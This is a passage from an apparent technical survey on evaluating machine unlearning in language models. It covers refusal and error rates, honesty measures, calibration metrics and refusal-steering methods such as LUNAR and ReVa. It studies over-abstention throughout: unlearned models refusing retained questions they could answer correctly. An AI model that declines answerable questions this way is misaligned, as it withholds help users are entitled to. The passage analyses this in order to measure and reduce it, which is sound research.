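|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 160 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 80% | 5% | 16% |
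| Model A | 120 | 16 | 62 | 2 | 60% | 31% | 12% |
| Model B | 120 | 66 | 12 | 2 | 60% | 6% | 35% |

The last two columns follow formulas in the survey by Wen and colleagues:

$$\text{over-abstention rate} = \frac{\text{declined}}{\text{all retained questions}}, \qquad \text{error rate among answered} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{correct}+\text{wrong}}$$

Both models lost 20 points of accuracy. Model A lost them by refusing to answer, while more than a third of Model B's answers are false.

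Both rates are needed. Model A has a lower error rate than the original model because it declines 14 questions that the original got wrong, but it also declines many that the original got right. Judged by error rate alone, it would seem more truthful. The negative Hallucination Costs of refusal training on Llama probably have the same cause.

The formula for over-abstention also counts refusals that do no harm. Suppose a question-by-question comparison shows that, of the 62 questions Model A refused, the original also declined 10, got 14 wrong and got 38 right. Only those 38 refusals are over-abstention in the strict sense, because only there could the model have given a right answer. They are 24% of the 160 questions the original answered correctly, whereas the 62 refusals together are 31% of all 200 questions.

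A developer who needs a single score can use effective reliability, which Wen and colleagues define as the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions. It is 0.65 for the original model, 0.52 for Model A and 0.27 for Model B. A refusal scores zero and a wrong answer cancels out a correct one, which is too lenient on errors if the questions are medical.

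With 200 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points. That margin is small enough to distinguish Models A and B on refusals and errors, but too large to detect a loss of two or three points.

### Missing answers and invented ones

An entailment check can automatically separate lost answers from new errors, but its direction matters. On TOFU's retained authors, Yuan and colleagues check whether the reference answer implies the reply. A reply that contains little of the answer can pass, because it has little content that could contradict or go beyond the reference.

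After forgetting 20 authors, the model trained with NPO and the KL retain term had a higher entailment score on the retained authors (0.72) than the model trained to refuse with the answer preservation loss, IDK+AP (0.63). But its ROUGE was lower (0.32 against 0.71), as was its token entropy (0.53 against 0.97), so its replies contained far less of the answers and were much more repetitive.

For real people, whose reference answers are very short, Yuan and colleagues reversed the check and asked whether the reply implies the reference. A reply passes only if it contains the true answer, but it can also contain invented claims. Running both checks on every reply takes little compute. If the reply fails to imply the reference, the answer is missing or wrong, and if the reference fails to imply the reply, the model has added something or refused. Using both checks works best when the reference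 answers are full sentences, because a one-word reference implies almost nothing.

### Replies the scorer can't read

Format loss can make a model look much better or much worse than it is, depending on the test. After Gu and colleagues applied SimNPO to their 8-billion-parameter model, its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 63.8% to 55.8%, which suggests moderate damage. But its correct answers to open questions about general knowledge fell from 1,720 to 39, and it followed the instructions for a separate test only 0.8% of the time. The results probably differ because standard MMLU scoring compares the probabilities of the four options, so a model can score well without being able to write a usable reply.

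IDK+AP had the opposite effect on Zephyr 7B. The model still answered 1,502 open questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before unlearning, but it followed instructions on only 26.6% of the items, down from 99%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same method left instruction-following at 100%. A method that preserves the format of one model's replies may therefore not preserve another's.

The 26.6% may also include refusals. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" might say it when the instructions ask for "Yes" or "No", and an automatic scorer would count that as a format error. The tester has to read some of the failed replies to find out how to fix them.

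### Where to sample the questions

Unlearning usually does the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set, so a test that covers only distant subjects will miss much of it. After Yuan and colleagues used NPO with a retain term to remove ten TOFU authors, ROUGE remained high on questions about real authors (0.92) and world facts (0.91), but was only 0.53 on the retained fictitious authors.

The neighbour questions should include people or topics that weren't in the retain set during training, as in Yuan and colleagues' test on real people. Otherwise the test mainly shows that the retain term preserved the examples in that set.

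Evaluations still need a separate sample of unrelated facts, because in that test IDK+AP lost a larger share of its TriviaQA accuracy than of its Model Utility on neighbours.

The last sample should consist of questions that had no answer before unlearning. If unlearning has made the model overconfident, it may start to answer them. If refusal training has made it too likely to refuse, it will decline more of them, which is an improvement only if it still answers similar questions that do have answers.

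Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, provide a large collection for this purpose, with 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They cover six situations in which a model should abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal views.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram.
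- The user's intention is unclear.

The datasets include answerable questions, and each question has a label for whether the model should abstain. The most useful questions for testing unlearning come in pairs. For school mathematics, for instance, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the original problem and added a copy without the information that precedes the final question. A model that has become more cautious in general will decline both, whereas one that recognises missing information will decline only the copy.

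Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judges whether each reply abstains, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its 12% error rate is larger than many of the changes unlearning causes, so the tester should check its judgments on the unlearned model's replies. The definition of abstention is also broad and includes caveats and partial answers.

The original model's scores determine which datasets are worth running. Across the 20 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and the Llama 3.1 family, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions ranged from nearly 100% on a set of unknowable facts to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. Unlearning can't lower a rate that is already zero or raise one that is already 100%, so only datasets with rates in between can reveal changes in both directions.

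Ordinary fine-tuning changes these scores too. Kirichenko and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 model family through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning improved abstention in most situations but sharply reduced it when the context lacked a detail. An unlearned model has also had extra fine-tuning, so a fair control is the original model fine-tuned for as long on the retain set alone.

Papers calculate abstention recall differently, and the invented models show how much this matters. Suppose both also face 100 unanswerable questions and decline 70. AbstentionBench compares these refusals with the labels, so both models have a recall of 70%. The formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed chances to abstain:

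$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct refusals}}{\text{correct refusals}+\text{answers to unanswerable questions}+\text{wrong answers to answerable ones}}$$

Recall is 70/116, or 60%, for Model A and 70/166, or 42%, for Model B. The order reverses for precision, the share of refusals that were appropriate, which is 53% for Model A and 85% for Model B. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because the models they tested seldom refused without reason. That no longer holds after refusal training, so a report needs both figures.

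### Three measures from the honesty study

Gu and colleagues also measured whether unlearning preserves honesty on retained knowledge. These are their results for Zephyr 7B:

| Model | Number correct | Instruction-following (%) | Agreement rate (%) | Resistance to misleading examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1,591 | 99.0 | 87.88 | 53.37 |
| RMU | 1,597 | 98.4 | 89.63 | 51.60 |
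| ME+GD | 1,496 | 98.4 | 91.46 | 46.80 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 1,512 | 86.8 | 83.00 | 67.47 |

Number correct is the count of right answers on a set of open questions about general knowledge. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fall because the model has lost facts, stopped following instructions or begun to refuse too often. ME+GD and RMU with refusal training lost similar numbers of right answers (95 and 79), but the count doesn't show whether their users would get refusals or errors.

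The agreement rate is the share of "Yes" replies a model gives when asked whether its own answers are reasonable. The model first gives a short answer to a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It is then given the question and its answer and must reply "Yes" or "No".

The agreement rate doesn't take the correct answer into account, so a model can score well by agreeing with its own mistakes. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 505 of the general knowledge questions correctly, down from 1,720, but its agreement rate fell only from 86.2% to 83.6%. A model that answered "Yes" to everything would score 100%. The highest rate in the table, 91.46% for ME+GD, is therefore poor evidence of honesty, especially as that model gave the fewest correct answers of the four.

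The 83.00% for RMU with refusal training probably reflects a loss of format rather than a fall in agreement. The decimals suggest that the scores were calculated in different ways. If the test had 500 questions, 99% instruction-following means 495 usable replies, and 435 "Yes" replies out of 495 is 87.88%. The scores of RMU and ME+GD likewise match whole numbers of "Yes" replies out of 492, which is 98.4% of 500. The refusal-trained model's instruction-following rate implies 434 usable replies, but no whole number out of 434 gives 83.00%, while 415 out of 500 does. The paper's formula divides by "evaluation responses", which could mean either all replies or only the usable ones.

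On this reading, the refusal-trained model said "Yes" in 415 of its 434 usable replies (96%) and rejected its own answer in only 19, compared with 60 for the original. The other 66 replies were neither a clear "Yes" nor a clear "No". The model's score fell because it stopped answering in the required form, not because it contradicted itself more often.

The misleading robustness score tests whether bad examples in a prompt lead the model astray. Gu and colleagues used 1,928 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, none of which has A as its right answer. Each prompt begins with solved examples. In the misleading version, every example gives A as its answer. They ran both versions with and without written reasoning in the examples, and calculated the share of accuracy lost each time:

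$$\text{Inc} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{misleading}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{MRS} = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{Inc}_{\text{without}}+\text{Inc}_{\text{with}}}{2}\right)$$

The original model's score of 53.37 means that misleading examples reduced its accuracy by almost half on average. RMU barely changed the score, ME+GD made it worse, and refusal training after RMU improved it by 14 points.

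That improvement may not mean the model became more honest. The score depends on the relative loss in accuracy, so a weak model can score well. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 30% scores 50, while one that falls from 24% to 21% scores 87.5, even though it gives fewer right answers than the first with misleading examples. A model that is less influenced by the examples in its prompt will also resist bad ones, and the refusal-trained model had become worse at following instructions. Its MMLU score of 56.8%, compared with 58.5% before unlearning, makes a general collapse unlikely. The accuracies with normal and misleading examples would settle this, but the results table has only the final score.

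The paper's main text instead describes the measure as the share of cases in which the model resists the pattern and answers correctly both with and without written reasoning. That version wouldn't reward a weak model. The published scores most likely follow the appendix's formula, since it is given in full.

### Why a better TruthfulQA score can be a bad sign

Yuan and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, in its MC1 format. Each question has one true option, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. The benchmark has 817 questions, so the published accuracies convert into whole numbers of correct answers. The table compares the TruthfulQA results with those on TriviaQA, where the model writes the answer itself, and with Model Utility on neighbours.

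| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | Right answers of 817 | TriviaQA | Model Utility (neighbours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.3611 | 295 | 0.5108 | 0.6145 |
| GA+GD | 0.3929 | 321 | 0.0744 | 0.2436 |
| IDK+GD | 0.3244 | 265 | 0.2477 | 0.0000 |
| IDK+AP | 0.2705 | 221 | 0.3360 | 0.5311 |

TruthfulQA scores are misleading on their own. Gradient ascent raised the model's score, even though the model could no longer answer most trivia questions. IDK+GD also scored higher than IDK+AP, although IDK+GD refused almost every question about neighbours and IDK+AP kept most of its Model Utility.

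GA+GD's gain of 26 answers could be chance, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent samples. IDK+AP's loss of 74 answers is about four standard errors, so it is probably real, though it did not occur with LoRA.

Even a real gain doesn't require new knowledge. Suppose the model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.02 and the true option 0.01, and so chooses wrongly. Gradient ascent lowers the misconception to 0.0001 and the true option to 0.0005. The true option now ranks first and the score goes up, although the model has become 20 times less likely to write it. If asked the same question without answer options, the model would almost certainly write something else.

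A multiple-choice score can still help find the cause of a loss, as it does on the forget set. If the score holds steady while accuracy on open questions about the same facts falls, the model is probably refusing or answering in the wrong format. If both fall, the model has probably lost the facts. The comparison needs the same facts in both forms, which TruthfulQA and TriviaQA don't provide, so a developer has to write false options for some of the open questions in the retained sample.

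## Measuring calibration after unlearning

Once a developer knows how many retained questions the model now gets wrong, the next step is to check whether its confidence fell along with its accuracy. If both fell, a confidence filter can hold back the weak answers, but otherwise it lets wrong answers through with the right ones.

### ECE, maximum calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester records how confident the model was in each of N answers and whether the answer was right. The tester then sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence:

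$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.90, of which 45% are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.55, of which 50% are right. The gaps are 0.45 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.29. A filter that kept only this model's more confident answers would keep the less accurate group.

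Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.45:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. For a question with K options, it adds up the squared differences between the probability p of each option and the ideal value y, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_{ik}-y_{ik}\big)^2$$

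The Brier score is 0 for a model that is always certain and right, and 2 for one that is always certain and wrong. If the example above used four-option questions and the model split its remaining probability evenly among the other three options, its score would be 0.85. That is worse than the 0.75 it would get by giving every option 25%.

The 25% model also shows why ECE is not enough. It is right about a quarter of the time and its confidence is about 25%, so its ECE is close to zero even though its answers are useless. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate right options from wrong ones.

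### Calibration on multiple-choice TOFU

Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, measured all three on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a version of TOFU that turns each question into a choice between four shuffled options. They took the model's probabilities for the four options, rescaled them to sum to one and counted the highest as its confidence. They then made the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors with GA, gradient difference (GA plus ordinary training on the retain set), NPO and DPO, using LoRA. These are the results for 10%:

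| Model | Retain set: accuracy | Retain set: ECE | Retain set: Brier | Forget set: accuracy | Forget set: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning TOFU | 0.266 | 0.516 | 1.144 | 0.273 | 0.497 |
| Before unlearning | 0.694 | 0.039 | 0.410 | 0.672 | 0.068 |
| Retrained model | 0.639 | 0.038 | 0.478 | 0.586 | 0.083 |
| GA | 0.235 | 0.209 | 0.841 | 0.206 | 0.245 |
| Gradient difference | 0.476 | 0.133 | 0.689 | 0.474 | 0.136 |
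| NPO | 0.527 | 0.101 | 0.601 | 0.534 | 0.108 |
| DPO | 0.483 | 0.052 | 0.648 | 0.514 | 0.046 |

Shukla and Modi conclude that models keep a similarly low calibration error after unlearning, but at this size that holds only for DPO. The retain-set ECE rose by a third after DPO, but it more than doubled after NPO, more than tripled after gradient difference and grew fivefold after GA. All four values are still far below the 0.516 of the model that had never seen TOFU, but that is a weak standard because the ECE was 0.039 before unlearning.

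The retain-set ECE at the other sizes follows the same order, except that the smallest request did no harm to calibration:

| Model | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Retrained model | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| GA | 0.032 | 0.108 | 0.209 |
| Gradient difference | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| NPO | 0.029 | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.052 |

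Despite its low ECE, DPO cut accuracy on the retain set from 0.694 to 0.483, a larger drop than on the authors the model was supposed to forget. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it must have fallen too, by between 12 and 30 points. Confidence that falls along with accuracy is the best outcome a developer can hope for once the knowledge is gone, but the user still gets wrong answers to about half the questions in the retain set.

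The best method also depends on whether it is judged by ECE or the Brier score. On the retain set, NPO has twice DPO's ECE but a better Brier score and higher accuracy. If NPO's error is mostly overconfidence, a later correction could remove much of it, but recovering the answers that DPO lost would require more training.

The GA model's accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing, and its Brier score of 0.841 was worse than that of a model that gives every option equal probability. Its F1, which drops when a model rarely picks some of the options, was only 0.155 on the retain set. A model that always picks the same letter would score about 0.10, so the GA model probably chose one letter most of the time.

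The 10% results should be treated with some caution. That forget set has 400 questions, so every accuracy on it should be a multiple of 0.25%. The accuracies for the retrained model and all four unlearned models are not multiples of 0.25%, so those models may have answered a different number of questions from the original model. The 5% results don't have this problem, and there too only DPO kept its ECE close to the original model's.

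### How much of an ECE is chance

ECE is never zero in a small sample, even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the accuracy in each bin varies by luck. If the answers spread evenly over the bins, the ECE from luck alone is roughly:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{chance}} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)\,M}{N}}$$

Here p is the model's accuracy, about 0.7 for the model before unlearning. M is 8 rather than 10 because the highest of four probabilities can't be below 0.25, which leaves the two lowest bins empty. The table compares this estimate with the ECE of the model before unlearning. That model had learned all the authors in the same way, so any difference between the rows comes mainly from the number of questions.

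| Test questions | Number | ECE from chance (calculated) | ECE before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, 1% | 40 | 0.16 | 0.174 |
| Forget set, 5% | 200 | 0.07 | 0.082 |
| Forget set, 10% | 400 | 0.05 | 0.068 |
| Retain set, 10% forgotten | 3,600 | 0.02 | 0.039 |

The 1% forget set has only 40 questions, so almost all of the ECE measured on it could be due to chance. After unlearning, the four methods had ECEs between 0.212 and 0.266 on this set, and the retrained model had an ECE of 0.212. With so few questions, these differences are too small to distinguish the methods.

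The number of bins also affects ECE. When Shukla and Modi used 100 bins instead of 10, the ECE of the original model on those 40 questions rose from 0.174 to 0.298, because most bins then held one answer or none. On the retain set at 10%, the same change raised ECE only from 0.039 to 0.051. ECE values from papers that use different numbers of bins are therefore comparable only if the test sets are large.

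MCE is even less stable, since one nearly empty bin can determine it. The model before unlearning had an MCE of 0.107 on 99% of the authors, 0.289 on 95% and 0.070 on 90%, although the three sets share most of their questions. MCE can help find bins to inspect, but it is too unstable for ranking methods.

### The shortcut measure

Shukla and Modi also claim that unlearned models rely more on shortcuts, which are words that correlate with an answer without being a reason for it. A model can be well calibrated and still choose its answers this way, and they call this a reliability paradox, following earlier work on text classifiers.

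Their measure combines two calculations. Integrated gradients estimates how much each word of the prompt influenced the chosen answer. It moves the input in small steps from an uninformative baseline x′ to the real prompt x and adds up how strongly the score M_y of the chosen option responds to each word:

$$\text{IG}(x_i) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial M_y\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

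Local mutual information then measures how closely a word w goes with an answer label y across the whole dataset:

$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

In this test, a prediction counts as shortcut-cued if at least one of the ten most influential words in the prompt is also among the 5% of words with the highest local mutual information (LMI) for the chosen label. For example, one question asks how Andres Santiago Cruz's family background influences his writing about parenting. The DPO model chose the correct option, but its prediction counted as shortcut-cued because "does" and "about" met both conditions.

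This is the share of shortcut-cued predictions on the retain set, in per cent:

| Model | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning TOFU | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Before unlearning | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Retrained model | 87.5 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| GA | 87.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Gradient difference | 85.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| NPO | 85.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| DPO | 85.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 |

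With 10% forgotten, the share of questions on which the model took shortcuts rose from 85.0% to 92.5% after every unlearning method, but it was also higher, at 90.0%, in the retrained model, which has never undergone unlearning. Shukla and Modi don't state the number of test questions, but every value in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 questions. If there were 40, the original model took shortcuts on 34, the retrained model on 36 and the unlearned models on 37, so the evidence that unlearning itself adds shortcuts is a difference of one question. In the 1% and 5% runs, no unlearned model had a higher share than the retrained one.

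The measure is also very easy to trigger. A model that had never seen TOFU, and so could not have learned its quirks, scored 80%. LMI favours frequent words because it multiplies by word frequency, and the words flagged in the published examples are "does", "about", "been", "in" and "for". If the order of the options is random, as Shukla and Modi describe, none of these words can be consistently linked to a letter. They report that changing the cutoffs moves all the models' shares together and keeps their order, but this doesn't help much when the models are one question apart.

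### ECE on forgotten questions

A model can have a low ECE on the forget set whether it remembers the set or has forgotten it. A model that remembers everything and is 95% sure of answers that are 95% right has an ECE of zero, and so does one that has forgotten everything and gives each of four options 25%. In the 10% run, DPO had a lower ECE on the forget set (0.046) than the model before unlearning (0.068) or the retrained model (0.083), but this doesn't show that it was better at forgetting than either.

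A retrained model is a better reference than an ECE of zero, but a less useful one on this version of TOFU. The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors and still picked the right option 58.6% of the time. Some questions can be answered from their wording alone. One asks how Catherine Marianne Pfeiffer's upbringing features in her writing, and the right option is the only one that doesn't begin with the same phrase about her parents' careers. Another asks why Yigal Abramovitz is known for humor literature, and two of the wrong options are psychological thrillers and dark poetry. On questions like these, ECE measures how well the model's confidence matches the accuracy of its guesses.

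Mixing forgotten and retained questions in one ECE can hide miscalibration on both. Suppose a model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions. It gets 30% of the 50 questions about forgotten authors right and 90% of the 50 about retained authors. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is zero, although the model is overconfident by 30 points on the forgotten authors and underconfident by 30 points on the retained ones. The tester should calculate ECE separately for the forget set, the neighbours and unrelated knowledge.

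ECE also does not account for refusals. If the model refuses 90% of forget-set questions, an ECE calculated on the other 10% describes only the answers that refusal training did not prevent. For the forget set, average confidence and refusal rate, each reported alongside the original model's figure, are easier to interpret than ECE.

### From four options to open answers

All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, which Shukla and Modi list as a limitation. Calibration may differ in ordinary conversation because rescaling the four option probabilities discards everything else the model might have written. Suppose an unlearned model gives the opening of a refusal 99.9% of the probability, option A 0.08% and the other three options 0.02% together. After rescaling, it looks 80% sure of A, although in conversation it would almost always refuse. Rescaling can also hide overconfidence.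 If a model gives an irrelevant token 99% of the probability and each option 0.25%, it looks completely unsure after rescaling.

Open answers also have no obvious single confidence value. A long true answer can have a tiny probability because there are many ways to phrase it. A tester can sample many replies and use the share that agree in meaning as the confidence value, but nobody seems to have calculated an ECE this way before and after unlearning.

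Even a smaller change of format can affect whether a model passes a test of forgetting. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that unlearned TOFU authors in English met the benchmark's criterion for forgetting when questioned in English, Spanish, Italian or Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it when the same Hindi questions were in their native script. The study did not measure calibration, but its result is a reason to doubt that confidence measured on lettered options applies to free text.

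### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the usual repair for poor calibration. With raw scores z and a divisor T, the probabilities become:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With a temperature of T = 1.6, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for two options become 0.80 and 0.20. A T below 1 sharpens the probabilities. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions stays the same. The tester picks the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

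*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) fitted T on 200 true and 200 false facts and measured ECE on 200 separate test facts. With this correction, the ECE of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.144 to 0.062, and that of Gemma4-31B-Base was 0.075. By the rough formula above, chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 questions, so neither corrected model is clearly miscalibrated.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found a much larger error in the other direction. Llama 3 8B was far less confident than its accuracy justified, with an ECE of 0.475, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.031. For Qwen2.5-7B, scaling reduced ECE from 0.083 to 0.067. The researchers seem to have fitted and tested T on the same 740 facts, which probably makes the ECEs after scaling slightly too low.

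Both papers calibrated the models before unlearning, and neither reports an ECE afterwards. The old T may no longer fit, since the same model's ECE rose from 0.039 to 0.209 after GA in the TOFU results. A developer who relies on the model's probabilities should therefore fit T again after unlearning, on retained questions that the training didn't use.

Temperature scaling with a single T can't correct the model's confidence on two groups of questions that have different calibration errors. If the model is rightly 90% sure of retained facts and wrongly 90% sure of invented answers about a forgotten person, any T that lowers its confidence in the invented answers also makes it underconfident about the retained facts. Scaling works when unlearning has made the model equally overconfident on all subjects.

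### Using confidence to judge forgetting

Calibration also affects measurements of forgetting, because some tests use the model's confidence to decide whether it still knows a fact. Wei and colleagues represent each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and ask the model whether the relation holds, with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" as the answer. After temperature scaling, they calculate the entropy of the three probabilities. The model counts as knowing the fact if "Yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy is at most 1 bit, the value for an even split between "Yes" and one other answer.

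They then look for related facts from which somebody could infer the forgotten one. Starting from the forgotten fact's subject, they question the unlearned model about neighbouring facts in a public knowledge base and keep the chains of up to three known facts that lead to the forgotten fact's object. OpenAI's o4-mini language model rates from 0 to 5 how well the chains support the forgotten fact. The effectiveness score is the average proportion by which unlearning lowers this rating.

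One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised its entropy from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, so it no longer counted as known. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for its link with Brookfield Office Properties (0.512 bits) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.441 bits), and the judge inferred the forgotten fact from these. The inference is plausible but not valid, because an architect can work for a company without designing all its buildings.

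Across five unlearning methods, two models and 200 target facts, counting these chains usually lowered the measured effectiveness by at least 20%. For NPO with LoRA, it fell from 0.389 to 0.244 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.181 to 0.010 on Llama 3 8B. When Wei and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for counting a fact as known, fewer supporting facts qualified and unlearning looked more effective.

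Calibration has to come before the entropy test. Without scaling, an underconfident model such as Llama 3 8B would fail the entropy threshold on many facts it retains, and a tester would mistake its low confidence for forgetting. An overconfident model would pass on facts it no longer retains.

The score in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* uses confidence more directly. A chain of facts is only as strong as its weakest fact, so the confidence C of a chain is the lowest confidence among its facts. If the unlearned model gets any fact in the chain wrong or answers "Unknown", the chain scores 1. Otherwise it scores the relative loss of confidence:

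$$s = \frac{C_{\text{before}}-C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

A chain that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.25, and one that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 scores −0.6. After LoRA training on the target facts alone, Qwen3.5-27B averaged −0.168 with NPO, −0.377 with NPO plus a retain term and −0.643 with GA plus a retain term. These negative averages mean the model had become more confident about facts that help reconstruct the ones it was meant to forget.

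At least two explanations are possible. The extra training may have strengthened the related facts, or it may have made the model more confident about everything, in which case the old temperature no longer fits. Measuring ECE after unlearning would help distinguish them.

Scoring a wrong answer as 1 creates another weakness, because a broken model gets full marks. Gemma4-31B-Base scored 1.000 after the researchers used GA to remove the target facts and every fact supporting them. But it no longer gave any of its earlier answers to questions about neighbouring facts, and it scored zero on a reasoning test.

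### Confidence the model states in words

Chatbot users see a model's confidence in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", or as a percentage if they ask for one, not as token probabilities. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well this stated confidence matches accuracy after unlearning.

The closest evidence comes from models before unlearning. Wei and colleagues asked the model for a numerical confidence in each fact, found the numbers inaccurate, and used token probabilities instead. They also observed that some unlearning methods damage the model's ability to answer with only "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", and a model that can't do that is unlikely to give a usable percentage.

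A tester could ask the unlearned model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, calculate ECE from the stated confidences, and do the same with the original model. The tester should count replies without a usable number separately, because leaving them out would restrict the test to questions on which a damaged model still follows instructions.

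## Teaching a model that has forgotten to say so

Suppression can remove an answer, but the model then tends to make up another. Refusal training gets the model to output "I don't know" but often leaves the answer in place. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to remove the knowledge and have the model truthfully respond that it doesn't know.

### Steering forgotten subjects towards a refusal

Chat models decline some questions without any unlearning, such as questions about countries that don't exist. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, use this existing behaviour. They record a model's activations at one layer for the forget set and for a reference set of prompts that the model declines. The difference between the two averages is a vector r, and training shifts every forget-set activation by it:

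$$a'(x) = a(x) + r, \qquad r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) - \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f} a(x)$$

The later layers then receive activations for a forget-set question that resemble those for a question the model can't answer. Training usually changes a single matrix in one layer, and a retain term keeps the activations for other questions close to their original values.

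The reference prompts determine what kind of refusal the model gives. Harmful requests trigger its safety refusals. As an alternative, the researchers wrote 200 questions about fictitious objects, to which the model replies that it doesn't have the information. They chose the layer whose replies were closest to an admission of inability and furthest from refusals citing unrelated reasons such as danger or ethics.

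One test question asks for the effective date of a contract between two invented companies, Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA. After unlearning with LUNAR, Llama 2 7B replied that it could not determine the date, while the model unlearned with NPO and the retrained model each made one up. Shen and colleagues aim to imitate a retrained model that states its inability to respond, but their own retrained model doesn't do that here, and LUNAR's reply is more honest.

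Gu and colleagues apply a similar idea to a model that has already lost the knowledge. They argue that ordinary refusal training creates only a shallow link between certain wordings and the phrase "I don't know", which breaks when a user rewords the question. Their method, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), has four steps:

1. Unlearn the forget set with RMU, which pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random direction.
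2. Ask the RMU model 20 questions that it can't answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. A system prompt tells the model to admit when it doesn't know.
3. Record the activations at the last token before each reply, in all 32 layers, and average them over the 20 questions. This gives one refusal vector r per layer.
4. Train the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to r at a chosen layer.

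The loss in the last step is RMU's, with the refusal vector in place of the random direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta^{(l)}(t;x) - c\,r\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Gu and colleagues set c to 0.8 and trained for at most 150 batches of four texts. A heavily weighted retain term on Wikipedia articles protects other knowledge. The 20 questions are unrelated to biology, so a developer can reuse them for other forget sets.

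LUNAR adds the same vector to every activation, which preserves the differences between forget-set questions. ReVa pulls every token towards a single point, which removes those differences at that layer. ReVa's vector is also a plain average, whereas LUNAR's is a difference between two groups. ReVa's vector therefore includes everything the 20 prompts have in common, such as the long system prompt, as well as the model's readiness to decline.

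### How well ReVa worked

Gu and colleagues tested ReVa on Zephyr 7B with the biology questions of WMDP. The model declined 60.86% of the open questions at first and 45.42% after the follow-up question, compared with 26.17% after refusal training on the same RMU model. With BLUR, a variant of RMU, ReVa raised the two rates to 64.31% and 63.00%. The RMU version kept almost all of the original model's general knowledge, answering 1,592 general questions correctly, against 1,591 before unlearning.

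The method also trains quickly, taking about 6 minutes on two graphics cards, compared with 211 minutes for IDK+AP, the refusal training with an answer preservation loss. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 6 minutes include the RMU step, which takes about 4 minutes.

The BLUR result implies that 98% of the refusals held, but the follow-up test favours models that tend to answer "Yes". This model also answered "Yes" 95.40% of the time when asked whether its own answers were reasonable, the highest rate in the main comparison.

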